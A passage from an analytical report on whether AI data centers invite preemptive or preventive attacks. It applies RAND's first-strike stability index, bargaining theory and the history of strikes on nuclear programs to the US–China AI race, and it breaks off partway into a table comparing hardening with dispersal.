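The UAE has gone furthest in rethinking how to build data centers. In September, six people familiar with the five-gigawatt project told Reuters that officials were revising it, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The original plan was for a single ten-square-mile campus. The first gigawatt will probably still be built there, with added protection, but the rest will probably be spread around the country. Officials are considering putting some of the data centers underground and the most sensitive, such as those that hold military data, inside mountains. The redesign also includes air defenses, and probably blast-resistant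 concrete and extra backup power and cooling. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it was continuously reviewing the details. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan or what the changes would cost.

Russia's digital ministry is discussing protection for data centers with the military. A decree that Vladimir Putin signed in August, before the October strikes, allows the state to take over the administration of poorly protected facilities. Brookings cautions that reinforced buildings, underground sites and air defenses are costly and may not reliably stop a long campaign by swarms of cheap drones or attacks on the off-site power supply.

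Iran has widened its threats, warning in October that if the war resumed there would be "no more red lines" and that data centers and AI facilities with American links could be targets. Officials told Reuters that Iran had also drawn up detailed plans to attack undersea internet cables in the Gulf, according to The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026). Burying a data center in a mountain would not protect the cables that connect it to users abroad.

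## Does vulnerable compute reward whoever strikes first?

The states that attacked data centers in 2026 were already at war. Crisis stability concerns an earlier moment, when two governments are still at peace but each suspects the other is about to attack. Vulnerable compute makes that moment more dangerous only if a state would lose less by striking first than by letting its rival strike first.

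For a state in that position, let *F* be its loss in a war that it starts and *S* its loss in a war that its rival starts. Let *p* be the state's estimate of the chance that the rival will attack if the state waits. A state that waits loses nothing if the rival holds back and *S* if the rival attacks, so its expected loss is *pS*. A state that strikes first loses *F* for certain. The state therefore has a reason to strike first when *pS* is greater than *F*, that is, when *p* is greater than *F*/*S*.

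Suppose two states use their AI campuses to direct their missiles and aircraft. Each would lose 100 units if the other attacked at full strength. By destroying the other's campuses first, either could cut the counterattack to 60 percent of that strength and lose only 60 units. The threshold is then 60/100, or 0.6, so each state should wait unless it thinks an attack is more than 60 percent likely. If a first strike were so effective that the attacker lost only 10 units, the threshold would be 0.1, so an ambiguous intelligence report might be enough to start a war.

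The political scientist Richard Betts (2003), in *Striking First*, makes the same point without algebra. The losses from starting a war are certain, while the chance that the enemy will attack is below 100 percent, so the burden of proof lies on those who want to strike. This comparison leaves out any losses from staying at peace. A state that expects to fall steadily behind loses something by waiting even if no attack ever comes, which is a reason for preventive attack rather than preemption.

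### How RAND measured the incentive

Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, worked on this comparison at RAND in the 1980s. In his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (RAND, 2008), he argued that leaders in a deep crisis would compare striking first with waiting and perhaps being struck first, and that leaders on both sides would do this at the same time. He was objecting to American planners' usual test of deterrence, which asked whether a first strike would leave the Soviet Union worse off than peace would. That test was easy to pass, because a modest number of surviving American weapons could do terrible damage.

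*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) uses the term first-strike stability for a situation in which neither superpower believes that a crisis would give the other a reason to attack first. Kent meant this to be narrower than crisis stability, which also depends on stress, false information and misjudged intentions. He thought it was possible to quantify the incentives created by the forces themselves, but not these other factors.

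Kent and David Thaler did so in RAND's *First-Strike Stability*, a report of 1989. For each superpower, they divided the cost of striking first by the cost of striking second, and then they multiplied the two ratios:

Index = (*C*₁/*C*₂ for the United States) × (*C*₁/*C*₂ for the Soviet Union)

The index runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 if either side could avoid all cost by striking first, and 1 if striking first would reduce neither side's cost. Each side's ratio equals its threshold, *F*/*S*, so the index is the product of the two thresholds. In the invented example, it is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36.

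Kent defined a war's cost to a country as the share of its "value" (such things as population and war industries) that the war destroyed, plus 0.3 times the share of the enemy's value that survived. He assumed that each side would want to hurt the other but would care less about that than about its own losses. If each side lost 70 percent of its value, the cost to each would be 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79. Kent chose the weight of 0.3 himself, and the method works with other weights.

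To estimate the damage, the team assumed that the first striker would attack the other side's weapons in order, starting with the attacks that would achieve the most. It would attack submarines in port and bombers on the ground first, then missiles in silos, and finally the areas where submarines patrolled. The surviving weapons would then be used against cities and industry. The first retaliatory weapons would do the most harm because they would hit the most valuable targets. About 2,000 weapons could destroy 80 percent of American value but only about 55 percent of Soviet value, which was less concentrated.

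Kent's team found that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had much to gain by striking first, which surprised some people because many thought the two sides' forces were dangerously unstable. They concluded that the types of weapons and the way each side deployed them mattered more than their number, so cutting the arsenals could reduce stability. Putting forces on alert early in a crisis looked stabilizing, because bombers ready to take off and submarines at sea are harder to destroy. Some forms of cheating on arms control also looked stabilizing, since an enemy cannot target weapons it cannot find, but the team decided not to emphasize that finding.

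One finding about missile basing bears directly on large AI campuses. In 1983 a presidential commission argued for placing new MX missiles, each with ten warheads, in silos. Kent writes in his RAND memoir that this reduced first-strike stability because it put more of the country's nuclear capability at a few points. A Soviet planner could hope to destroy ten warheads by hitting one silo. If the same warheads had been spread over ten times as many silos, hitting one silo would have destroyed at most one warhead.

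Kent normally used the index to compare one set of forces with another, and did not think it measured the absolute stability of any of them. An index of 0.36 is not a 36 percent chance of anything. Because the index is a product, it also hides differences between the two sides. Thresholds of 0.95 and 0.6 give almost the same index as two thresholds of 0.75, but in the first case one government is noticeably quicker to strike. Leaders may also not calculate at all. *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (Davis, 1989) considers leaders who strike first out of desperation or fatalism, for whom no threshold means much.

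### Protection on one side or both

Suppose one or both states in the invented example protect their campuses. Protection reduces the owner's loss in a full-strength attack from 100 units to 60 and lets the owner retaliate at 95 percent of full strength after a first strike.

| | State A: *F*, *S* and threshold | State B: *F*, *S* and threshold | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is protected | 60, 100, 0.60 | 60, 100, 0.60 | 0.36 |
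| Only A is protected | 36, 60, 0.60 | 95, 100, 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Both are protected | 57, 60, 0.95 | 57, 60, 0.95 | 0.90 |

When only A protects its campuses, the state whose threshold rises is B. If B strikes first, A's counterattack now costs it 95 units instead of 60, so B has almost nothing to gain from speed. A's own threshold is still 0.6, because its protection reduces its losses by the same proportion whoever starts the war. But A can see that B has little reason to attack, so A's estimate of *p* should fall, and with it A's own reason to strike. Survivability on either side therefore calms both. (In Kent's formula A's threshold would rise a little as well, because A would do more damage when it retaliated, and the formula counts that in A's favor.)

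When both are protected, *F* is 57 and *S* is 60. Each government would have to be more than 95 percent sure of an attack before striking, and no warning system is likely to justify that much confidence. Both sides would lose less in a war, with the loss to the side hit first falling from 100 to 60, but the advantage of going first has almost gone. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) follows this logic in arguing that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient. It presents this as a way to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course the race to AGI (AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) takes, rather than as a way to win the race.

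Some kinds of protection can increase the incentive to strike first. Kent and his colleague Randall DeValk imagined that the United States and the Soviet Union had each built missile defenses able to stop 3,800 warheads, and that the Soviet Union had the larger arsenal and many more warheads accurate enough to destroy silos. In this scenario, the Soviet Union could survive a nuclear war only if it struck first. If the United States struck first, its attack on the silos would fail, the Soviet Union would reply with 7,000 warheads, and 3,200 would get through. If the Soviet Union struck first, it would destroy enough American missiles to limit the reply to 3,800 warheads, all of which its defenses could stop.

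A defense that can handle a weakened counterattack but not a full attack reduces *F* far more than *S*, which lowers the threshold. In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded that nationwide missile defenses, built in competition with the other side's missiles, would generally erode first-strike stability, although a small system might handle accidental launches without doing so. Air defenses around data centers would raise the same problem if they could stop only a weakened attack, and if striking the enemy's data centers first would weaken its attack.

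### Destroying a campus does not disarm its owner

The invented example assumed that striking first would reduce the rival's ability to strike back. Without that assumption, most of the incentive to preempt disappears. The Egyptian bombers that Israel destroyed on the ground in 1967 could no longer bomb Israel. But destroying a rival's training campus leaves its missiles, drones and submarines intact, and the rival can use them on the attacker's own campuses. Striking first therefore doesn't protect those campuses, so *F* is about equal to *S* and the threshold is close to 1, even if every campus on both sides is completely exposed.

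Russia's experience fits this. Attacking Ukrainian data centers first did not keep Ukrainian drones from disabling Russian ones a few weeks later.

A government that fears for its missiles is also under pressure to fire them before it loses them. Exposed data centers don't create that pressure, because they can't be fired. The government can instead copy the model weights to other sites, move urgent work elsewhere and wait to see whether the attack comes. If it does, the government can take its time retaliating, because the enemy's campuses will be in the same place next week. Leaders whose means of retaliation are safe can check a warning before they act on it, which removes the haste behind Schelling's spiral of fear.

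An attack would also have to be very large to leave a country like the United States without AI. The world's five largest AI campuses are all American, but together they probably hold less than a fifth of the country's AI compute. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. That seems right for an attack meant to remove most of a country's compute. Setting back a single developer would take far fewer weapons, but it would do little to protect the attacker from retaliation.

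In the unprotected example, the risk of nuclear war raises the threshold for striking first. Suppose any attack on campuses carries a 10 percent risk of a nuclear war costing 1,000 units. That adds 100 to both *F* and *S*, and the threshold rises from 0.6 to 160/200, or 0.8. But suppose a state that is struck first can keep the nuclear risk down to 5 percent by replying carefully. *S* is then only 150, which is less than the 160 for *F*, so even certainty that the rival will attack would not justify striking first.

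An attacker might instead expect no retaliation. Data centers hold a lot of equipment but few people, and a government might hesitate to risk nuclear war over buildings. If the victim did nothing, the attacker would lose little and *F* would be small. This is probably the most plausible reasoning that would lead a cool-headed government to attack. After Russia struck Ukraine's data centers, Ukraine was willing to strike Russia's even though Russia is a nuclear power, which is a reason to doubt that a victim would hold back. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, and a government in a peacetime crisis would have more to lose.

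The hope that an attack will go unanswered weakens the case for preemption in another way. If fear of escalation keeps both sides from answering attacks on data centers, the rival also has less to fear from waiting than the worst case suggests. To preempt on this hope, a state would need to believe both that its rival was about to attack and that the rival would not retaliate if struck first. Those two beliefs are an odd basis for starting a war, although governments have held less consistent ones.

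### What would make compute more like a missile force

The big campuses would be much more like missiles if armed forces came to depend on them. AI might choose targets, run cyber operations or help commanders keep track of a battle. Destroying the campuses would then weaken the enemy's response, as in the invented example, so whichever side attacked first would suffer less. The Modern War Institute already lists disrupting military operations among the reasons an adversary might attack data centers. It also says that in a regional war, China might try to restrict data flowing from the Malaysian state of Johor to Singapore, which provides logistical support to the US military. It thinks China would more likely do this by putting diplomatic pressure on Malaysia, because it finds a direct Chinese attack there hard to imagine.

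A military can partly control how much it depends on a large AI campus. Using a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so an army that relied on AI to find targets could keep copies of the model's weights, and enough chips to run them, at protected bases. An army that wanted many thousands of AI agents to attack and defend computer networks at once would find it harder to do without a large campus. The incentive to strike first depends on whether losing the campus would weaken the military's response in the first hours or days. An attacker would gain little if the military could move the work to other sites soon enough to prevent that.

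Nuclear forces are the most worrying case. If one country's AI became good at finding a rival's missile submarines, the rival might attack its AI campuses early in a war to keep the submarines hidden. The rival would be defending its own ability to retaliate, which strategists since Wohlstetter have regarded as the foundation of stability, but the country it attacked might still think a nuclear war was starting.

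Compute could also be worth fighting over if keeping it meant keeping a lasting lead in AI. Kent's formula cannot represent this because it assigns no benefits to war. Even a side that suffers no damage and destroys everything the enemy values has a cost of zero, which is the lowest possible and the same as in peace. Leaving out benefits was sensible for nuclear war between the superpowers, but it suits AI less well if a state thinks that a few months with the only working campuses would bring it decades of military superiority.

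Even then, the attacker would benefit only if it kept its own campuses. A rival with its missiles intact could destroy them, setting both countries back and perhaps leaving a third in the lead. Striking first would help only if the victim could not destroy the attacker's compute, chose not to, or ran out of time. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* raises the last possibility. A state that reached superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, before anyone attacked it could prevent an attack altogether. If progress were fast enough, a campus that survived a few extra weeks might decide the outcome, so the delay before retaliation, which would usually make little difference, would matter.

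*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the American–Chinese race as a series of games and reaches a more pessimistic result. In the simplest game, both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other regardless of what the other does, so both choose sabotage. The outcome gets worse when Root adds AI "wonder weapons", repeated play or the option of preemptive strikes. Cooperation becomes possible only when the games include dangers that both countries share, such as AI that escapes human control or spreads to others.

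This is a prisoner's dilemma, which has different policy implications from the *F*/*S* model. In the *F*/*S* model, reassurance works because a state that is confident its rival will hold back prefers to hold back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, that state would still prefer to attack, and reassurance would only convince it that the attack will be easy. Which model fits depends on the payoffs. Root's version is believable for covert sabotage, because the victim may never trace it and the attacker therefore risks little. With an open attack on campuses in a nuclear power's territory, the attacker stands to lose so much that peace looks like the better choice for any state that does not expect to be attacked, unless it is very afraid of being overtaken.

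### How often states have struck first out of fear

Preemptive wars are rare. Betts cites the political scientist Dan Reiter, whose 1995 article *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* found only three in about a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on its neighbors in 1967.

Betts thinks only the last of these was clearly justified. Within its 1967 borders, Israel could have been cut to pieces by an Arab offensive. It also had to call up its reserves to match the Arab armies, and it could not keep so many workers in uniform for long without wrecking its economy. Waiting was therefore damaging even if no attack came. In Korea, China feared that American troops would cross its border, but Betts thinks they almost certainly would not have. China's estimate of *p* in the threshold was therefore much too high. Historians' doubts about the old account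 of 1914 make the First World War a questionable case too.

Lindley's *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (2006) estimates that 29 percent of the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997, or about 23 wars, were preemptive or preventive, with a range of 19 to 33 percent. Lindley counted a war whenever a state content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it, and the data did not record whether the threat was immediate or years away. Preventive wars therefore probably account for most of the difference between this estimate and Reiter's. Betts also finds preventive wars common if one accepts the attackers' own explanations.

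The count also depends on how loosely people use the word "preemptive." *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study released by the US Defense Department, calls the Manhattan Project a "preemptive race" because the United States feared that Nazi Germany was also building an atomic bomb. By that standard, the race to build AGI is already preemptive, even though it has not involved an attack.

The political damage from striking first helps explain why true preemption is so rare. On the morning of October 6, 1973, Israel's leaders expected Egypt and Syria to attack within hours. The chief of staff asked for permission to strike first, but Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, largely because she feared Israel would lose American support if it appeared to have started the war. With *p* close to 1, waiting made sense only if *F* was at least as large as *S*, and the loss of Israel's main ally would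 have made *F* very large. A state that bombed American or Chinese data centers in a crisis would face a similar problem with its own allies and trading partners.

Reiter's finding is good evidence that fear alone seldom starts wars, and it should lower estimates of the chance that fear of losing data centers will start one. It is weaker evidence about how much vulnerable forces raise the risk of war. The nuclear powers spent enormous sums on submarines, silos and warning systems so that neither side would have to strike first, and that spending may be part of why there has been no preemptive nuclear war. A count of wars also leaves out crises that came close, such as Cuba in 1962. One of the three cases, if it belongs on the list, was a war that killed millions of people, so preemptive war can be a serious danger even if it is unlikely.

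In each case, the state that struck first feared an army or air force that it believed would soon be used against it, and it attacked that force or tried to act before it could. No state on Reiter's list went to war to save its factories or laboratories by destroying someone else's. Fear of an imminent attack on data centers would be a new reason for preemption, and a poor one as long as their chips do not direct the weapons.

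## When would a state attack a rival's AI project to stop it getting ahead?

A government that expects no attack may still want to strike because it fears how strong its rival will become. The political scientist Jack Levy describes preventive war as one of several strategies based on "better-now-than-later" logic.

Such a war is hard to explain because war destroys things the two sides could have shared, so both should prefer a bargain that gives each roughly what it would expect to get by fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon offered explanations for why governments sometimes fail to find that bargain. One is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reason to exaggerate them. Another is that a state may be unable to bind itself to a deal that it will later be strong enough to break. Scholars call this a commitment problem,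 and it is the usual explanation for preventive war.

### Why a rising state's promises are hard to believe

Suppose two states share something worth 100 units a year for ten years. If they fought a war, each would lose 50 units and the winner would take everything for the remaining years. This year they are evenly matched, but from next year one of them, the rising state, would win a war nine times out of ten.

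If the two states fight now, each can expect 450 units, which is half of the 1,000 total minus 50 for the cost of the war. If they split everything evenly for ten years, each gets 500. Both would prefer the even split, but it will not last, because from next year the rising state could expect 760 units from a war and only 450 from keeping to the split. It would then demand better terms, and the declining state would have to accept almost anything, since it could expect only 40 from fighting. Even if the rising state handed over all 100 of this year's units, the declining state could count on only 140 in total, so it does better by attacking now, when it can expect 450.

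The rising state may intend to keep its promise, but its rival has to rely on that intention for nine years, with no way to enforce the promise.

Robert Powell, another political scientist, showed in 2006 that peace depends heavily on the size and speed of the shift in power. If the rising state's chances of victory improved by only 5 percentage points a year, it could keep the peace by giving its rival 95 of the first year's 100 units and smaller amounts after that. A slow shift leaves time to renegotiate, but a sudden one can make the rival lose more than the rising state can offer in advance.

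Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues that superintelligence would make this problem unusually severe. A country that breaks a treaty today risks losing trade and military partners, but one that used superintelligence to outgrow the rest of the world or disarm its rivals would have little to fear from such penalties. Delaney thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain this kind of dominance. Other governments might happily accept a rival's superintelligence if they could be sure of sharing the wealth and keeping their independence, but nobody could guarantee that.

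Fearon's other explanation, private information, also applies to AI. Delaney points out that outsiders can estimate a data center's capacity from satellite images but find it much harder to learn which algorithms run there, especially if developers keep their best models to themselves. Two governments may therefore disagree about who is ahead, which makes a bargain harder to reach.

The argument is weaker if the race stays close. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that the race has no finish line, so the United States would not win by being a week ahead. The size of the gap matters, and China is unlikely to lose its place as a great power if its AI remains nearly as good as America's. The American lead in late 2026 is a few months. A lead that short would produce the sudden shift in Powell's argument only if AI sped up its own development so much that the lead grew instead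 of shrinking.

### A simple test

A government considering a preventive attack has to weigh a certain cost against an uncertain danger. Let π be the chance that the rival's project will bring a decisive shift in power, and *L* the loss to the government if it does. Let *s* be the share of that loss that an attack would avert, and *K* the cost of attacking, including the risk of escalation. An attack pays if

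*s* × π × *L* > *K*

Suppose *L* is 1,000, *s* is 0.3 and *K* is 20. The attack is then worthwhile only if π is above *K*/(*sL*), or about 0.07. If π is 0.05, the attack averts an expected loss of 15 units, which is less than *K*. If π is 0.1, it averts 30 units, which is more than *K*.

Two advisers who agree about both sides' chips and missiles could still give opposite advice if one puts the chance of a decisive shift at 5 percent and the other at 10. No intelligence agency can reliably tell which estimate is right for a technology that does not yet exist. The decision would therefore depend on what leaders believed about AI, and perhaps on who had briefed them.

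The other numbers matter just as much, and 20 is a low figure for the expected loss from attacking a nuclear power. A 2 percent risk of a catastrophic loss of 1,000 units would account for all 20, leaving nothing for lesser retaliation.

| What the government believes | *s* | *L* | *K* | Attack pays if π is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.3 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.07 |
| The attack averts less of the loss | 0.1 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.20 |
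| Its own nuclear weapons would limit the loss | 0.3 | 200 | 20 | 0.33 |
| Attacking carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe | 0.3 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.33 |
| Both the limited loss and the 10 percent risk | 0.3 | 200 | 100 | Never |

The share *s* differs from the share of compute that an attack destroys, because destroying a campus delays the project, and the delay helps only a state that can use it. A six-month delay might avert most of the loss for a state that is five months behind, but almost none for one that is three years behind.

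The test also compares attacking only with doing nothing, but governments have other choices. Suppose that stealing the rival's models would avert 0.2 of the loss with almost no downside. An attack that averts 0.3 then improves on theft by only 0.1, so the threshold triples to 0.2. A government could also wait and keep the option of attacking later, unless it thinks the rival will soon be too well protected.

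Deniable sabotage can pass the test even when bombing fails it. If a cyberattack would avert only 2 percent of the loss, but the attacker would lose only 1 unit by launching it because the victim might never trace it, the threshold is 0.05. A state worried about a rival's AI project would therefore probably try sabotage long before it considered missiles. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for deterring bids for AI dominance, relies on the threat of such sabotage.

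### What leaders would have to believe

The fullest study of preventive war over AI is by two RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A later version has the title *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter, quotes the four variables in its framework:

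1. The expected shift in the balance of power. The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and expect those changes to come quickly and last. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a state that is behind has time to catch up. This variable covers π and *L* in the test.
2. The effectiveness of an attack, which corresponds to *s*. If AGI depends on enormous training runs at a few vulnerable sites, attacking those sites achieves more.
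3. The cost of an attack, or *K*. The greatest potential cost is a general war, which could bring about the very ruin that the attacker was trying to avoid.
4. Whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable. This includes war as well as extreme demands that the rival might make once it is stronger. A government that thinks war is coming anyway will worry less about starting one, because it expects to pay most of the cost in either case.

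Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms. Leaders would have to expect a decisive and irreversible shift in power, believe that it would leave them at the mercy of an enemy, and think they could stop it by force without starting a general war. Each of these conditions is hard to meet, but a government that is badly frightened of a rival is likely to overestimate both the danger and the chance of a quick, clean strike. This makes the three beliefs more likely to occur together than they would be if they were independent.

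The study also finds that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A state that already has AGI can see what it is worth, while a state without it has to estimate π when deciding whether to risk war. The state with AGI may also have new weapons or defenses that reduce its losses from attacking. If this reasoning is right, the danger of an attack continues after one country gets AGI.

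Fearon himself doubts that the shift would be as large as Delaney expects. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, he argues that AGI would not give any country a reliable way to disarm a nuclear power whose forces are well prepared, or a perfect defense against its missiles. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect important systems from outside networks, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation. In his view, new weapons and a richer economy would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival, and would give it only limited power to coerce one.

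If Fearon is right, *L* is much smaller for the United States and China than for a country without nuclear weapons, and neither has much reason to take extreme measures to stop the other from getting AGI first. Even Fearon, the scholar best known for the commitment problem, does not think it applies with full force here. His argument is strongest against the fear of sudden conquest. It is less reassuring about decades of economic decline or subversion, and Fearon expects AGI to make propaganda and subversion more effective.

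In another chapter, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for stability than what it can really do. A disarming first strike may be impossible, but a government that fears one could still attack to prevent it. Mueller therefore advises the United States not to oversell AGI's military potential while the United States leads the race and its rival is insecure. He concedes that Washington has little influence over how AGI is portrayed, because AI companies attract investment by promising a revolution. Clark, a co-founder of one of those companies, Anthropic, sees the same dilemma. Fully informing leaders about powerful AI may make them more willing to attack, but keeping them uninformed is hardly a sensible policy either.

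The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in her own chapter that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge how close a rival is. She concludes that a faster and more open race might be safer. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues, by contrast, that speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. Openness seems more useful than speed for avoiding preventive war. Speed shortens the time in which governments can misjudge each other, but it also makes the shift in power more sudden, and Powell argues that sudden shifts make a bargain hard to reach.

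### Why China might not attack, and what would deter it

Mueller thinks China might not want to attack American AI projects, although most discussion of preventive war over AI assumes that, as the country behind, it would have the motive. Beijing could let the Americans make the expensive discoveries, copy them with the help of spying, and then use the technology more effectively. Bombing American laboratories would defeat that strategy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI that a private company had built.

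Mueller sees three broad ways to dissuade a government that wants to attack. The target can make an attack look unlikely to succeed, threaten to punish it, or make peace more attractive. The first method works only if the attacker has something significant to lose by trying. Otherwise it has little reason not to try an attack that will probably fail. Sabotage puts less at risk than bombing, so this is another reason to expect a state to try sabotage first.

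The threat of retaliation may deter preventive attacks less than preemptive ones. A state that attacks because it fears for its own data centers gains little if the victim can destroy them in reply, but a state that is losing the race may accept that exchange. Mueller compares it to a chess player who gives up a rook to take the opponent's queen. If every large AI data center in the United States and China stopped working tomorrow, the United States would lose far more compute than China and, for a time, its lead.

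That trade would look worse to Beijing after a year or two, because American companies can buy replacement chips much more easily than Chinese companies can, at least while Taiwan's factories keep running. But a desperate government might value even a temporary reprieve. To deter such a government, the victim would have to credibly threaten something worse than destroying that government's data centers in return. Both countries' nuclear and conventional forces probably make a large attack look too dangerous, but they do much less to deter a small attack or one the victim cannot trace.

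The third method matters because a state compares attacking with what it expects from peace. Mueller gives the example of Japan, which went to war with the United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation. A Chinese government that expected to lose the race permanently might reason the same way. Mueller suggests talks on shared risks and joint uses of AI, which would make peace a little more tolerable, though such promises again face the commitment problem.

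### The proposal to plan for strikes on China

Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, considered the reverse case, in which China is about to get ahead, in a paper published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Superpowers and AGI* assumes, rather than forecasts, that AGI is near or already exists, and examines what the two governments would do. One of its nine recommendations is a scenario exercise in which officials would explore what might lead Washington to intervene against a Chinese AGI project and what means it could use. Another is to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. Stokes also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI.

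Stokes listed diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military interventions, according to 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), an article on a Chinese-language news site in Canada. The military options included strikes on the data centers that train and run Chinese AGI, possibly before China had achieved it. A French account, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, quotes him as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to end in war. He was less worried about sabotage. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes his view that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation."

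At an online event a week after publication, Stokes went further, saying that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. Press coverage then left out most of the conditions. The headline of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presented a proposal to plan for an extreme case as a call to bomb.

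William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, said strikes would risk war between two nuclear powers. He called it "the height of recklessness" to attack data centers because of how China might later use them. 华侨网 acknowledged that a think tank's report is not government policy, but argued that openly discussing such strikes poisons relations and turns a hypothetical technology into an excuse for attacking civilian infrastructure. A Shanghai broadcaster's report, 看看新闻全球眼's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), featured the Chinese AI researcher Peng Jiahao, and its headline attributed the proposal to American anxiety.

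Hartung's objection concerns *K* and π, and Stokes's own analysis supports part of it. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, and might fail. He adds that AGI may not arrive suddenly or visibly. There may therefore never be a recognizable moment to strike China and stop it just short of AGI.

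An exercise could still be useful if it showed officials how unattractive the military options were. But publicizing it would give Chinese planners who read that American agencies should prepare to bomb their data centers more reason to think conflict is inevitable, which is the fourth variable in Burdette and Demelash's framework.

### What attacks on nuclear programs achieved

Governments have faced a similar choice for eighty years whenever a rival tried to build nuclear weapons. Kreps and the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked another country's nuclear program or seriously considered it. They found that states were more likely to do either when the two countries had already fought each other, when the country with the program was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policies differed sharply.

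All three conditions held between the United States and China in the early 1960s. The Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear sites and sounded out Moscow about cooperating, without success. A State Department study in 1964 then concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks. That September, President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a weapon than attack it without provocation, and China tested one a month later. In effect, they had lowered their estimates of π and *L*, and China's later behavior suggests they were right.

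Other governments held back for different reasons. The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites during their border conflict in 1969, but the United States made clear that it disapproved. India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant in the early 1980s, but Pakistan could have bombed Indian reactors in reply. In 1994 the Clinton administration prepared to strike North Korea's reactor, but it expected a war that could kill hundreds of thousands of people and chose to negotiate. That choice did not stop North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon twelve years later.

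Outside wars already under way, states have openly bombed nuclear facilities only a handful of times. The best-known cases are Israel's attacks on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the Israeli and American attacks on Iran in June 2025. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. Iran had already been the target of covert sabotage around 2009 and 2010, when a computer worm called Stuxnet destroyed about a thousand of its uranium centrifuges. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel. Iran did not go to war over the sabotage.

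This history suggests that a preventive attack on American or Chinese AI is unlikely in any given crisis, because both countries can retaliate in ways that Iraq, Syria and Iran could not. But it covers too few cases to support a precise estimate. Even if each of the four governments that held back had been 25 percent likely to attack, there would have been about a one-in-three chance that all four held back. And none of them believed that a rival's success would make that rival dominant forever, as some people now believe success in building superintelligence would.

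Attacks delayed nuclear programs by widely varying amounts. Syria never rebuilt its reactor, which had depended on North Korean help, and it fell into civil war four years after the attack. Iraq responded to the loss of a reactor in 1981 with a larger, secret program to enrich uranium. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded that the attack made Saddam Hussein more determined to get a bomb. By the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq was probably within a few years of having one. Estimates of how long the 2025 attacks delayed Iran's program ranged from a few months to about two years, and the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again eight months later.

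AI projects in the United States and China look more like the nuclear programs of Iraq and Iran than like Syria's single reactor. The engineers would survive most attacks on data centers, the model weights can exist in many copies, and each country has other sites. An attack might also convince a government to treat AI as a matter of survival rather than one priority among many. CNAS has described China's pursuit of AGI as a "messy and still-developing mix" of approaches. If American missiles destroyed China's largest data centers, its leadership would probably pursue AGI far more urgently and build the next data centers where they were harder to find.

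## How much do hardening and dispersal change what an attack achieves?

A government that fears an attack on its compute can protect it in two main ways. Hardening makes each site more difficult to damage, for example with reinforced buildings, air defenses or an on-site power supply. Dispersal spreads the same compute over more sites, so that each successful attack destroys less of it. Both are meant to increase survivability, the share of the compute's useful function that remains after an attack.

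Suppose a country spreads its compute evenly over *N* sites, and an attacker strikes *M* of them once each and disables each one with probability *k*. On average the attacker disables *kM* sites, so the expected surviving share is

1 − *kM*/*N*

The table uses invented numbers to compare hardening and dispersal. The last column gives the number of attacks needed to bring the expected surviving share below half, assuming the attacker spreads them evenly and strikes every site once before striking any again.

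| | *N* | *k* | Share surviving five attacks | Attacks needed to halve the compute |
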